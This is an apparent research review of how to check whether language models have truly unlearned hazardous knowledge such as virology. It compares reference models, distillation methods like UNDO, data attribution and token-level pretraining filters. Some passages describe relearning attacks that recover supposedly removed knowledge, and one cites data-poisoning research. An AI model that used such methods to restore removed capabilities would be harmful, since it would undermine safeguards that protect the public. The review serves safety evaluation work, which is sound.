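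Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of them for about six days. But most of those processors have other work, including serving customers, and a training run needs a large block of them in one place. On 100,000 H100s the same run would last more than three months, during which the company couldn't use that cluster to train its next product. That delay might deter a developer more than the expense, and it is a good reason to look for ways to produce a reference without a second full run.

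### Whether outsiders are catching up

An outside group has to pay for the run itself, and it needs the target model's data and training recipe. Whether it gets closer to the frontier or falls further behind depends on how fast its computing power grows compared with that of the largest runs.

Processor rental prices appear to have fallen only slightly since 2023. According to Epoch AI, one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s in 2024. The October 2026 index of completed rentals was $2.74, so most of that fall had been reversed, although the two measures aren't exactly comparable. Newer processors do more work per hour. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on low-precision arithmetic, so it lowers the cost of a training run if it rents for less than 2.5 times the H100's price and the run can use both equally well.

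Grok 4 used 22,000 times as much compute as the small reference. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year while an outsider's compute stays the same, that ratio would reach 110,000 in a year and 550,000 in two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Even if the outsider's compute grew at that rate, the ratio would double every year, reaching 88,000 after two.

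The gap in model size widens more slowly than the gap in compute, because training compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of text to parameters is fixed. If the compute ratio doubles in a year and both sides keep their ratio of text to parameters, the frontier model becomes only 1.4 times larger relative to the reference. If the outsider's compute doesn't grow, the frontier model becomes 2.2 times larger relative to the reference.

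Growth in frontier training compute could slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and developers can't keep extending them forever. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold (arithmetic), which is still faster than the chip supply is growing. But leading developers' budgets are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year.

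Algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same compute, lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Olmo 3 32B scored higher than Apertus 70B on most of the tests Olmo's developers ran, with about a sixth of the training compute. Some of that advantage reflects different goals, since Apertus covers many more languages and most of the tests were in English. Estimates of such progress vary enormously with the task and the level chosen. Epoch finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. That range also reflects cheaper hardware and lower prices, so it can't be used as a rate for training.

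Algorithmic progress, whatever its true rate, does little to close the gap between a matched reference and a frontier target, because the frontier developer can use the better methods too and may have found them first. The outsider also cannot save money by training the reference with a more efficient recipe than the target's, because the recipe would then be another difference between the two models.

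A reference for a model that already exists will at least become cheaper whenever the price of computing falls, because the compute needed to match the model stays the same. For Olmo 3 32B, that is about 1.2 million H100-hours. A well-funded outside group could already afford a reference for Olmo 3 32B, and the published data and code make a close match possible. But by the time a reference for today's largest closed models costs $3 million, those models will probably be several generations old.

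## Cheaper substitutes for retraining from scratch

Many published unlearning experiments include a reference model that was never trained on the knowledge to be removed. The researchers fine-tune an existing model on new facts and then try to remove some of them, so they can make the reference by repeating the fine-tuning without those facts, which takes very little compute. A developer worried about virology knowledge learned in pretraining can't do this and has to consider substitutes that save less compute or approximate retraining less closely.

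### References made by fine-tuning

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of words like "shadows" and "tides". A model might guess answers that follow such patterns without having seen them, so the team specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in the prompt.

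The target is a base model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. In the hardest version of the task, the target has to forget 20 authors, and the reference is a fresh copy of the same base model fine-tuned only on the 3,600 pairs about the other authors. Because the authors are fictional, the base model contains no information about them, so the reference exactly fits the definition of a retrained model. If a pair averages 100 tokens and training makes five passes over the set, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reference takes about three minutes on one H100 at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs (arithmetic).

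TOFU compares the two models by their truth ratios. GPT-4 paraphrases each correct answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact trained wording unusually likely, and writes five wrong answers in the same style. The truth ratio for a question is

R = average over the wrong answers of P(wrong | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right | question)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens, so each term is roughly the model's average probability per token. With invented figures for one question about an author's father:

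| Model | Right answer | Average of five wrong answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target before unlearning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Target after heavy unlearning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

The reference model gives the right answer about what the father did no more probability than the wrong ones. The heavily unlearned model gives the right answer less probability than the wrong ones, which there is no reason to expect from a model that was never trained on text about the author.

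TOFU then collects the truth ratios for all the forget questions and compares the two models' distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of each model's ratios that fall below every possible threshold, and the largest difference between the two shares is the distance D. If 20% of the reference model's ratios and 50% of the unlearned model's fall below 0.8, and no other threshold gives a bigger difference, D is 0.3. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good unlearning.

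With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a D of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a clear failure. With the 40 questions about two authors in the easiest version, the same D gives 0.055, which would pass at the usual 5% level (arithmetic). A high forget quality can therefore mean either that the models are close or that there were too few questions to tell them apart, so D is worth reporting as well.

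*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares results for the original answers with results for the paraphrases and finds that forget quality also depends heavily on which wording is used, so researchers need to choose a good test even when they have a perfect reference.

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) and *TULIP* (2026) still define forget quality this way, and *TULIP* also applies the method to invented sales contracts between companies. For hazardous knowledge, though, *TULIP* has no retrained model to compare with and treats accuracy near 25% on WMDP as the sign of success. As the longest-answer trick showed, a model can score far above 25% on those questions without any knowledge of virology.

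MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, also adds its forget set by fine-tuning and includes a retrained model. One of its measures uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a text was in the training data. The attack's AUC is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it always ranks training texts above others. The leakage score is

(AUC for the unlearned model − AUC for the reference) ÷ AUC for the reference

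so an AUC of 0.65 against a reference's 0.50 gives a leakage of 0.3. But Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE drops this comparison when it measures memorised passages and facts. There it scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the original, and lower is simply better.

#### Which measures detect the knowledge

Reference models that take little compute to train also make it possible to check the measures used to evaluate unlearning. For *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data that included the 400 TOFU forget questions or the same facts in another form, such as a biography. They fine-tuned 30 more on similar data without those facts, and checked how well 12 common measures separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, with an AUC of 0.95, while plain word overlap reached 0.79.

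None of those 60 models had gone through unlearning, so none had hidden knowledge. To test whether the measures could detect it, the team took roughly 400 unlearned models and kept those that a given measure classed as successful and that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. It retrained each on the forget set and compared the change in its score with the change in the reference's score. A result of 1 means the unlearned model recovered no faster than the reference. The result for the truth ratio was only 0.43, so the models it classed as successful typically recovered more than twice as much as a model learning the facts for the first time.

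The best measure overall was extraction strength, which records how short an opening of an answer is enough for a model to complete the rest word for word. It scored 0.92 at separating the two groups and 0.68 on relearning. Membership inference separated the groups well in most versions, but its results often changed when the team merely stored the weights at lower precision.

The same experiments show that a model can show less sign of the forgotten facts than the reference does and still be a poor match for it. Gradient difference trains a model to get worse on the forget set and stay good on the rest. On a combined scale where higher means less sign of the forgotten facts, it scored 0.97 and the reference scored 0.31. On the privacy measures, it scored 0.003 and the reference scored 1.00, because the model behaved so unnaturally on the forget set that it revealed what it had trained on.

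#### Whether late knowledge is like early knowledge

All these results concern facts that a model learned at the very end of training, from a small set of similar texts. Maini and his co-authors chose this setting to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A subject like virology, by contrast, appears in millions of documents from the beginning of pretraining, and the model learns it alongside other biology. The knowledge may therefore be spread more widely through the weights and be harder to separate from what the model should keep.

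That is plausible, but none of these experiments test it. A test would compare two models that learned the same facts, one throughout pretraining and the other in fine-tuning. Until someone runs that comparison, a failure on TOFU is probably more informative than a success. A method that can't remove facts about 20 invented authors is unlikely to remove knowledge of a whole science, but one that can may have succeeded only because the facts were isolated and recently learned.

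### A checkpoint from before the forget data

The model as it was before fine-tuning can sometimes serve as the reference, with no further training. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who fine-tunes an open model on private data and later has to remove some of that data's influence from the model. Anyone can download the open model, so an outsider without access to the rest of the private data could check the developer's claim to have done so.

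The original isn't quite the right reference, because it never trained on the retain set either, and that training changes how confident a model is about all questions of the same type. Miao and colleagues estimate the size of this change with a validation set, which contains similar questions that neither model trained on. They use GPT-4o mini to pick out the words that carry each answer, look up the probabilities the two models give those words, and compute a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for each set of questions:

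corrected gap = gap on the forget set − gap on the validation set

with zero as the minimum. If the models differ by 0.35 on the forget questions and by 0.30 on the validation questions, only 0.05 remains as a sign of incomplete unlearning.

The team checked the shortcut on 100 random validation sets, applying it each time to a model that had unlearned nothing and to a true reference. The p-values closely matched those from a direct comparison with the reference, with one outlier in 200 trials on the small Phi-1.5 model and none on Llama 2 7B. The team also tested six unlearning methods, and all scored close to the model that had unlearned nothing.

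These checks don't cover a model that overshoots, and the subtraction could fail badly for such a model because the distance measures the size of a difference but not its direction. Suppose fine-tuning on the retain set made the model more confident, producing a gap of 0.30 on the validation questions. Heavy unlearning then made it much less confident on the forget questions, producing a gap of 0.30 in the opposite direction. The corrected gap would be zero, which looks like a perfect result. But a true reference would have become more confident on the forget questions too, so the real gap could be as large as 0.60.

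For pretraining data, an earlier checkpoint helps only if the forget set was added late and in one block, as a newly licensed archive might be. The developer can go back to the last checkpoint before the archive and repeat the rest of the training without it. If the archive was added after a fraction s of the compute, this takes 1 − s of the compute of a full run, and the result is a genuine reference. Using the old checkpoint unchanged requires no further training, but it also lacks everything else the target learned afterwards.

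There is usually no checkpoint from before a model was trained on any text about a hazardous subject. If the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining data were in random order, the strong filter would flag its first document after about a dozen documents. The looser classifier setting would flag one after about a hundred, still far fewer than a large model is trained on before its first checkpoint.

### Filtering only the annealing data

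With the *Deep Ignorance* recipe, repeating only the annealing stage on filtered data takes about 9% as much training as a full run. But filtering only the annealing data would leave 90% of the model's exposure to the subject in place, if flagged documents are about as long as others. On that assumption, we calculate that the pretraining stage contained 42 billion tokens of flagged text and the annealing stage 4.7 billion.

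A target that had kept most of its virology knowledge could therefore match the resulting model and appear to have unlearned it. The comparison can still reveal failed unlearning, since a target that relearns virology even faster than this model has almost certainly not lost it.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's output probabilities. In the Korean experiment, a student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher, which had never been trained on Korean. Lee and colleagues then asked whether distillation would also work with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher, which is much easier to obtain.

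Researchers applied three existing unlearning methods to 100-million-parameter models to remove either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each unlearned model into a new model of the same design. The new models were much harder to retrain on the missing subject than the models they were distilled from. Some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The result depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher was trained with maximum entropy, a method that makes a model spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on forbidden text. That teacher had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A teacher trained with another method, which scrambles internal activations, had 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less robust. *DUET* (2026) reports a similar problem with a teacher that had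 unlearned too aggressively. Its student lost general knowledge and did not properly forget the forget set.

#### Resetting only part of the student

A student that starts from random weights has to learn everything again, so Lee and his co-authors developed a cheaper version called UNDO. First they unlearn the subject with a standard method. Then they damage the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise:

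new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

Finally, they train the damaged model to copy the unlearned one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retained subjects or has gone through the pretraining data once. With α at 0 there is no damage, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts from scratch. The value of α mattered much more than that of β, which they usually set to 0.1.

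They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model before distillation and 1 is a model trained on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

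Both savings are smaller than they look. The team counted compute in training steps, but each step of distillation also needs a forward pass through the teacher. If the teacher and student are the same size, this raises the work per step from 6 operations per weight and token to 8, so 60% to 80% of the steps works out to 80% to 107% of the operations needed to retrain. The saving in labels assumes that filtering requires a label for every document, but the *Deep Ignorance* classifier needed labelled documents equal to less than 0.05% of the corpus. Distillation's more important advantage may be that it doesn't depend on a filter that catches nearly everything.

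The team's largest test used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The student resisted seven relearning attacks better than the unlearned model did. It also scored 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge test, and other unlearning methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. In this test they compared UNDO with rival methods but not with a filtered Gemma, which would have meant repeating Google's pretraining.

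#### Why the student is only half a reference

If a developer distils its unlearned model and uses the student as the reference, comparing their scores on the forget questions is circular, because the student learned to copy the unlearned model's answers. If the unlearned model still answers some virology questions correctly, the student will learn to do the same. If it refuses whenever a question mentions a virus, the student will refuse too, although a never-trained model would have tried to answer.

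Relearning is less circular, because a student that starts from random weights doesn't inherit whatever is hidden in the target's weights. If the target relearns virology much faster than its own student does, the target must have held knowledge that its outputs did not reveal. This test could be useful to a developer that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run.

The result is harder to interpret if the student and the target relearn at the same speed. The target may have no hidden knowledge, or the student may have absorbed some of the knowledge through the teacher's probabilities. A student that UNDO only partly reset may also have kept some of it in its old weights. Ruling these out requires comparing the student with a model trained on filtered data, which Lee and colleagues could do only at 100 million parameters.

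### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

The last substitute is data attribution, a family of methods for estimating how each training example affects a model's outputs. If the estimates are good enough, one can subtract the effects of the forget set and predict what a retrained model would answer, without producing a reference model.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, did this with image classifiers. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded each model's output on a given image, expressed as a margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the right label. A regression then gave every training example i a coefficient βᵢ, the amount by which its presence raised or lowered that margin. The prediction for the retrained model is

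predicted output = current output − sum of βᵢ over the forget set

If the current margin is 5.0 and the three examples in the forget set have coefficients of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, the predicted margin is 3.8. Each image needs its own set of coefficients.

The team tested accuracy by comparing, for each image, the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 models it had actually retrained. The predicted distributions closely matched the real ones for almost all images. The coefficients had to include the effects of similar training examples on each other. Counting only each example's effect on itself worked for randomly chosen forget sets but not for forget sets of related images, which are more like a hazardous subject.

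The team then fine-tuned the original classifier to match the predicted outputs, and this worked nearly as well as matching the outputs of a retrained model. Matching the retrained model's outputs took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of its run to do as well on the forget set. These percentages exclude the compute used to estimate the coefficients, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as spent only once.

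The method is too expensive to use for a single reference. Georgiev and colleagues used between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models, all of them small (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-18 on part of ImageNet). A thousand runs of the *Deep Ignorance* recipe would cost about $43 million (arithmetic), compared with $43,000 for the exact reference they would replace. A faster estimator called TRAK needed a thousandth of the compute. Its results were less accurate, but still better than those of earlier unlearning methods. But according to Georgiev and colleagues, even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much compute as training the original model.

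The method could save more compute than it uses if a developer had many forget sets to compare, because the same coefficients work for all of them. A developer unsure which biology to count as hazardous could predict the effects of dozens of filters without training a model for each. That would require attribution to work for language models, which the team left for future work. An image classifier with ten labels has ten outputs per image, while a language model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. The forget sets are also much larger. Subtracting millions of small estimated effects might produce a large error, especially when the documents overlap as much as papers on one subject do.

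Even perfect predictions of a reference model's outputs would serve only half of its purpose. A reference is also fine-tuned to measure how quickly it learns virology, and a list of predicted outputs can't be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the target model to match the predictions doesn't help either, as the Korean experiment showed with the outputs of a real reference.

### The substitutes compared

Costs in the table are relative to one full training run of the model. The scale is the largest used in the experiments discussed here, and a dash means none of those experiments tested the substitute as a reference.

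| Substitute | Cost | Scale tested | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fine-tuning run (TOFU, MUSE) | Under 0.001% | 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning added the knowledge | Results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining |
| Original model with a correction (Miao and colleagues) | No training | 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning added the knowledge, and similar unused questions exist | May pass a model that overshoots |
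| Earlier pretraining checkpoint | None as it stands; 1 − s to repeat the rest | – | The forget set arrived late, in one block | No clean checkpoint exists for a widespread subject |
| Filter on annealing data only | About 9% with the *Deep Ignorance* recipe | – | Showing that a target has failed | May pass a target that kept most of its knowledge |
| Distilled student (Lee and colleagues) | 60–80% of the steps, 80–107% of the operations | 100 million parameters against a filtered model; 2 billion without one | Finding hidden knowledge by relearning | Copies the answers of the model under test |
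| Predicted outputs (Georgiev and colleagues) | 1,000 runs or more; at least about one run with faster methods | Small image classifiers | Comparing many forget sets | Leaves no reference model to fine-tune |

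## How the effect of filtering changes with model size

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in both published projects that measured it at several sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They estimate that an unfiltered model would need less than a seven-thousandth of the compute to match their most thoroughly filtered large model on the removed subject. The other evidence is more limited, and some of it suggests that the trend might not continue.

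### Three ways to remove medicine

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data because they could not train models large enough to show real weapons-related abilities. They wanted the models not to learn clinical medicine but still to learn closely related biology. They counted diagnoses, drugs, procedures, virology and immunology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

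They trained an unfiltered baseline and three filtered models at each of six sizes, using about 20 tokens per parameter from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web pages instead, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on medical tests.

Document filtering drops every page that a classifier flags as medical. Loss masking keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the medical tokens, though the model can still use them as context for the words that follow. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. For example, if a page contains "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", loss masking doesn't train the model to predict "inserted the catheter", but the model can use those words to predict "before lunch". With token removal, it has only placeholders in their place.

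The team labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can roughly describe. They found 600 medical features in an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so the team used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier.

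Labeling individual tokens helps because medical text is scattered. About 77% of the pages contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, and only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so document filtering removed harmless text and left medical sentences on other pages. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering always did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same damage to medical knowledge.

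Training all 24 models took about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train one 6.86-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model (calculated as 6PD). At the same GPU efficiency and the October 2026 index price, this training would cost a little over $4,000, not counting the team's trial runs and other experiments.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the removed subject. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next.

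Suppose the unfiltered models' loss on medical text follows a power law in the training compute C:

L(C) = A × C^(−a)

A filtered model trained with compute C has a higher loss, L_f. An unfiltered model would reach that loss with a smaller amount of compute, C′, where

A × C′^(−a) = L_f, so C′ = (A / L_f)^(1/a)

The slowdown is then

C / C′ = (L_f / L(C))^(1/a)

The exponent a is small for language models, so 1/a is large, and a modest difference in loss becomes a large slowdown:

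| Filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss | Slowdown if a = 0.05 | Slowdown if a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.10 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 1.20 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 1.56 | about 7,300 | 85 |

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. If the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05, an assumed but typical value, these slowdowns correspond to losses 1.56 and 1.19 times the baseline's. The two filters therefore differ much less in loss than in compute.

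Compute grows with the square of model size here, so a 30-fold slowdown is equivalent to making the model about 5.5 times smaller. The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million would. For token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model works out to about 22 million parameters.

The slowdown grew with size for all three filters, because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute than the baseline's did. If the filtered loss is B × C^(−b), with b smaller than a, then

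slowdown = (B / A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.04, the slowdown grows as C^0.2, so ten times the compute makes the slowdown 1.6 times larger. As long as b is above zero, a larger filtered model still predicts medical text better than a smaller one, but it falls further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

#### Does 7,000 go beyond the models they trained?

The 7,000-fold figure appears to fall outside the range of models the team trained. The paper's appendix says the team interpolated the baseline curve, which means reading values between models they had trained. But their largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as their smallest (the square of 1,816 ÷ 61). Leaving the model's vocabulary table out of the compute count, as some researchers do, raises the ratio to about 2,800, which is still below 7,000.

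An unfiltered model that matched the token-removal model would have needed about an eighth of the compute of the 61-million-parameter baseline. The paper lists a 13-million-parameter model, which would be small enough, but describes it only as the base for a deliberately weak classifier. So the team seems to have extended the line past its last point, and the appendix does not discuss this.

The finding doesn't depend on extending the curve below 61 million parameters. A figure above 890 means the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters must have predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model, which is already a very large effect. Whether the true slowdown is 2,000 or 10,000 depends on whether the curve stays straight below 61 million parameters. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the trained range.

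### Loss and answers to questions

Loss on medical text could exaggerate how much knowledge a token filter removes, because a model never trained to produce medical words gives them very low probability even where the sentence makes them obvious. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worried about a similar problem in their own experiments and adjusted each model's general tendency to produce each word before measuring its loss.

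Rathi and Radford checked their result with questions instead. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as the baseline on science and other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade free-text answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models' answers were 10 times less correct than the baseline's according to the main text, and up to 20 times less correct according to a figure caption. In one answer, the loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

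These tests cover only the 1.8-billion-parameter models. The smaller baselines were too weak to answer such questions, so a comparison would have shown no difference because both models would have scored near chance (a floor effect). The evidence for the trend with size therefore comes only from loss.

The filter also changed how the models responded to later training. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the token-removal model refused twice as often as the baseline, but it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A developer who gives a reference and a target the same refusal training can't assume that both will learn the same rule.

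### Relearning compared with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a trained model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal activity. Li and colleagues published it together with WMDP. It makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

h is the activity in a middle layer of the model, h₀ is that layer's activity before unlearning, and u is a fixed random direction. The left-hand term pushes the activity on forbidden text towards a meaningless pattern of strength c. The other term keeps the activity on all other text as it was, and α sets the weight of this term. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their unfiltered baselines, with medical papers as the forget text, old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain text, c = 20 and α = 100.

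They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that loss fastest, so that a poorly chosen rate would not make the model look resistant.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model started with about three times the token-removal model's loss, but most of that disappeared within a few steps.

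How much medical knowledge RMU appears to have left behind depends heavily on the reference model. The RMU model relearned medicine only slightly faster than the document-filtered model, a difference a developer might put down to chance, but comparing it with the token-removal model showed that it had clearly kept a lot. The document filter missed medical sentences on many pages, so the document-filtered model had probably learned some medicine too, and the factor of 1.5 probably understates how much RMU left behind.

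Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, whichever method the team used. This ratio fell fastest for RMU, so the gap between RMU and the filters widened with model size.

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with biology as the subject to remove, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, while a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

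| Model | Biology tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Share of the biology in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |

The last column is calculated from biology's 3.7% share of the training data. The filtered models had to train on most of the biology that the filter had removed, as expected if they had never learned it.

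In this experiment, document filtering resisted fine-tuning 6.5 to 7 times as long as RMU did, compared with 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's much larger model. The two teams removed different subjects from different data and fine-tuned in different ways, so multiples of RMU can't be compared directly between the experiments, and the higher figure here doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's trend.

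### How much mistakes in the filter matter

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how a worse one would do, they flipped its decisions at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the results. If a classifier is right with probability q and a fraction r of its decisions are flipped, the error rate is

1 − q(1 − r) − r(1 − q)

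so with q = 0.89, flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors, then levelled off. An improvement to a good classifier is therefore worth more than the same improvement to a bad one.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A larger model then learns the harmless subjects from what is left. In the team's tests, this worked better for larger models, but at every size the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else. That loss may be acceptable for a product, but it makes a reference model a worse match for its target.

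The token classifier can learn from fairly crude labels. When the team trained it on labels that marked whole sentences or documents as medical, the filter worked only slightly less well, although the gap widened as the models grew.

Text used in training before filtering begins has much the same effect as text the filter misses. Rathi and Radford switched on loss masking partway through training, again in models of up to 521 million parameters. Delaying it by 40% of the run made filtering about ten times less effective. This supports the earlier doubt about references that filter only the annealing data.

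### Filtering in larger models

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* summarises the project, which was mainly about GRAM, a method that stores each hazardous subject in its own removable part of the model. The team tested GRAM with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language.

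For comparison, the team trained models on filtered data. When a subject's part was deleted, the GRAM model performed like the filtered model at every size, and the difference between keeping the part and deleting it grew with size. The full paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), concludes that data filtering itself "scales favorably". This agrees with Rathi and Radford's trend, in models nearly three times as large as their largest and on subjects closer to the real concern. But this evidence is also based on loss, with no tests of what the models could do.

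Another Anthropic study shows how small the effect of a filter can look on multiple-choice questions. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained matched pairs of models, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above it, and the filter removed a third of that margin:

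(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose after filtering. They describe the models only as "medium" in size, so this result can't be plotted against model size. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Their study also shows that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on a model. A large prompted model was the best at spotting harmful text in synthetic test documents, but when the team added a prompted check to their filter, the resulting model's WMDP score went up slightly instead of down. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

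| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Evidence | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss, relearning | One size only |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss and relearning at all sizes, questions at the largest | Effect grows |
| Anthropic and AE Studio | 50 million to 5 billion | Four specialised subjects | Loss | Effect grows |
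| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.86 billion | Biological threats | Questions, relearning | One size only |
| Chen and colleagues | Not disclosed | Weapons | Questions | One size only |

The largest filtered model here with a published size and an unfiltered twin has 6.86 billion parameters, and the largest in a series has 5 billion. Developers have filtered bigger models. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity content from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI did not release an unfiltered twin, so nobody outside the company can measure the filter's effect.

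Another scaling study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026), examined how filtering affects the rest of the model. It tested filters that keep only high-quality web text and found that, with enough compute, using no filter gave the best results. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, a filtered model has to train on the same pages repeatedly, while an unfiltered model can still learn something from low-quality pages. Mohri did not try to remove a subject, so the result doesn't conflict with the others. But it suggests that a filter with many false alarms could reduce general ability more at large scale, where developers are already short of text.

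### Why the trend might reverse

A filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous text lets more of it through as the training set grows. Suppose medical text makes up 10% of the data and the filter misses 1% of that text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 61 million parameters would be trained on about 1.2 million tokens of medical text, and one with 1.8 billion would be trained on 36 million. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

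Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models therefore need more accurate filters. They cite experiments by Souly and colleagues (2025) on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew, so the share of documents a filter could safely miss would shrink.

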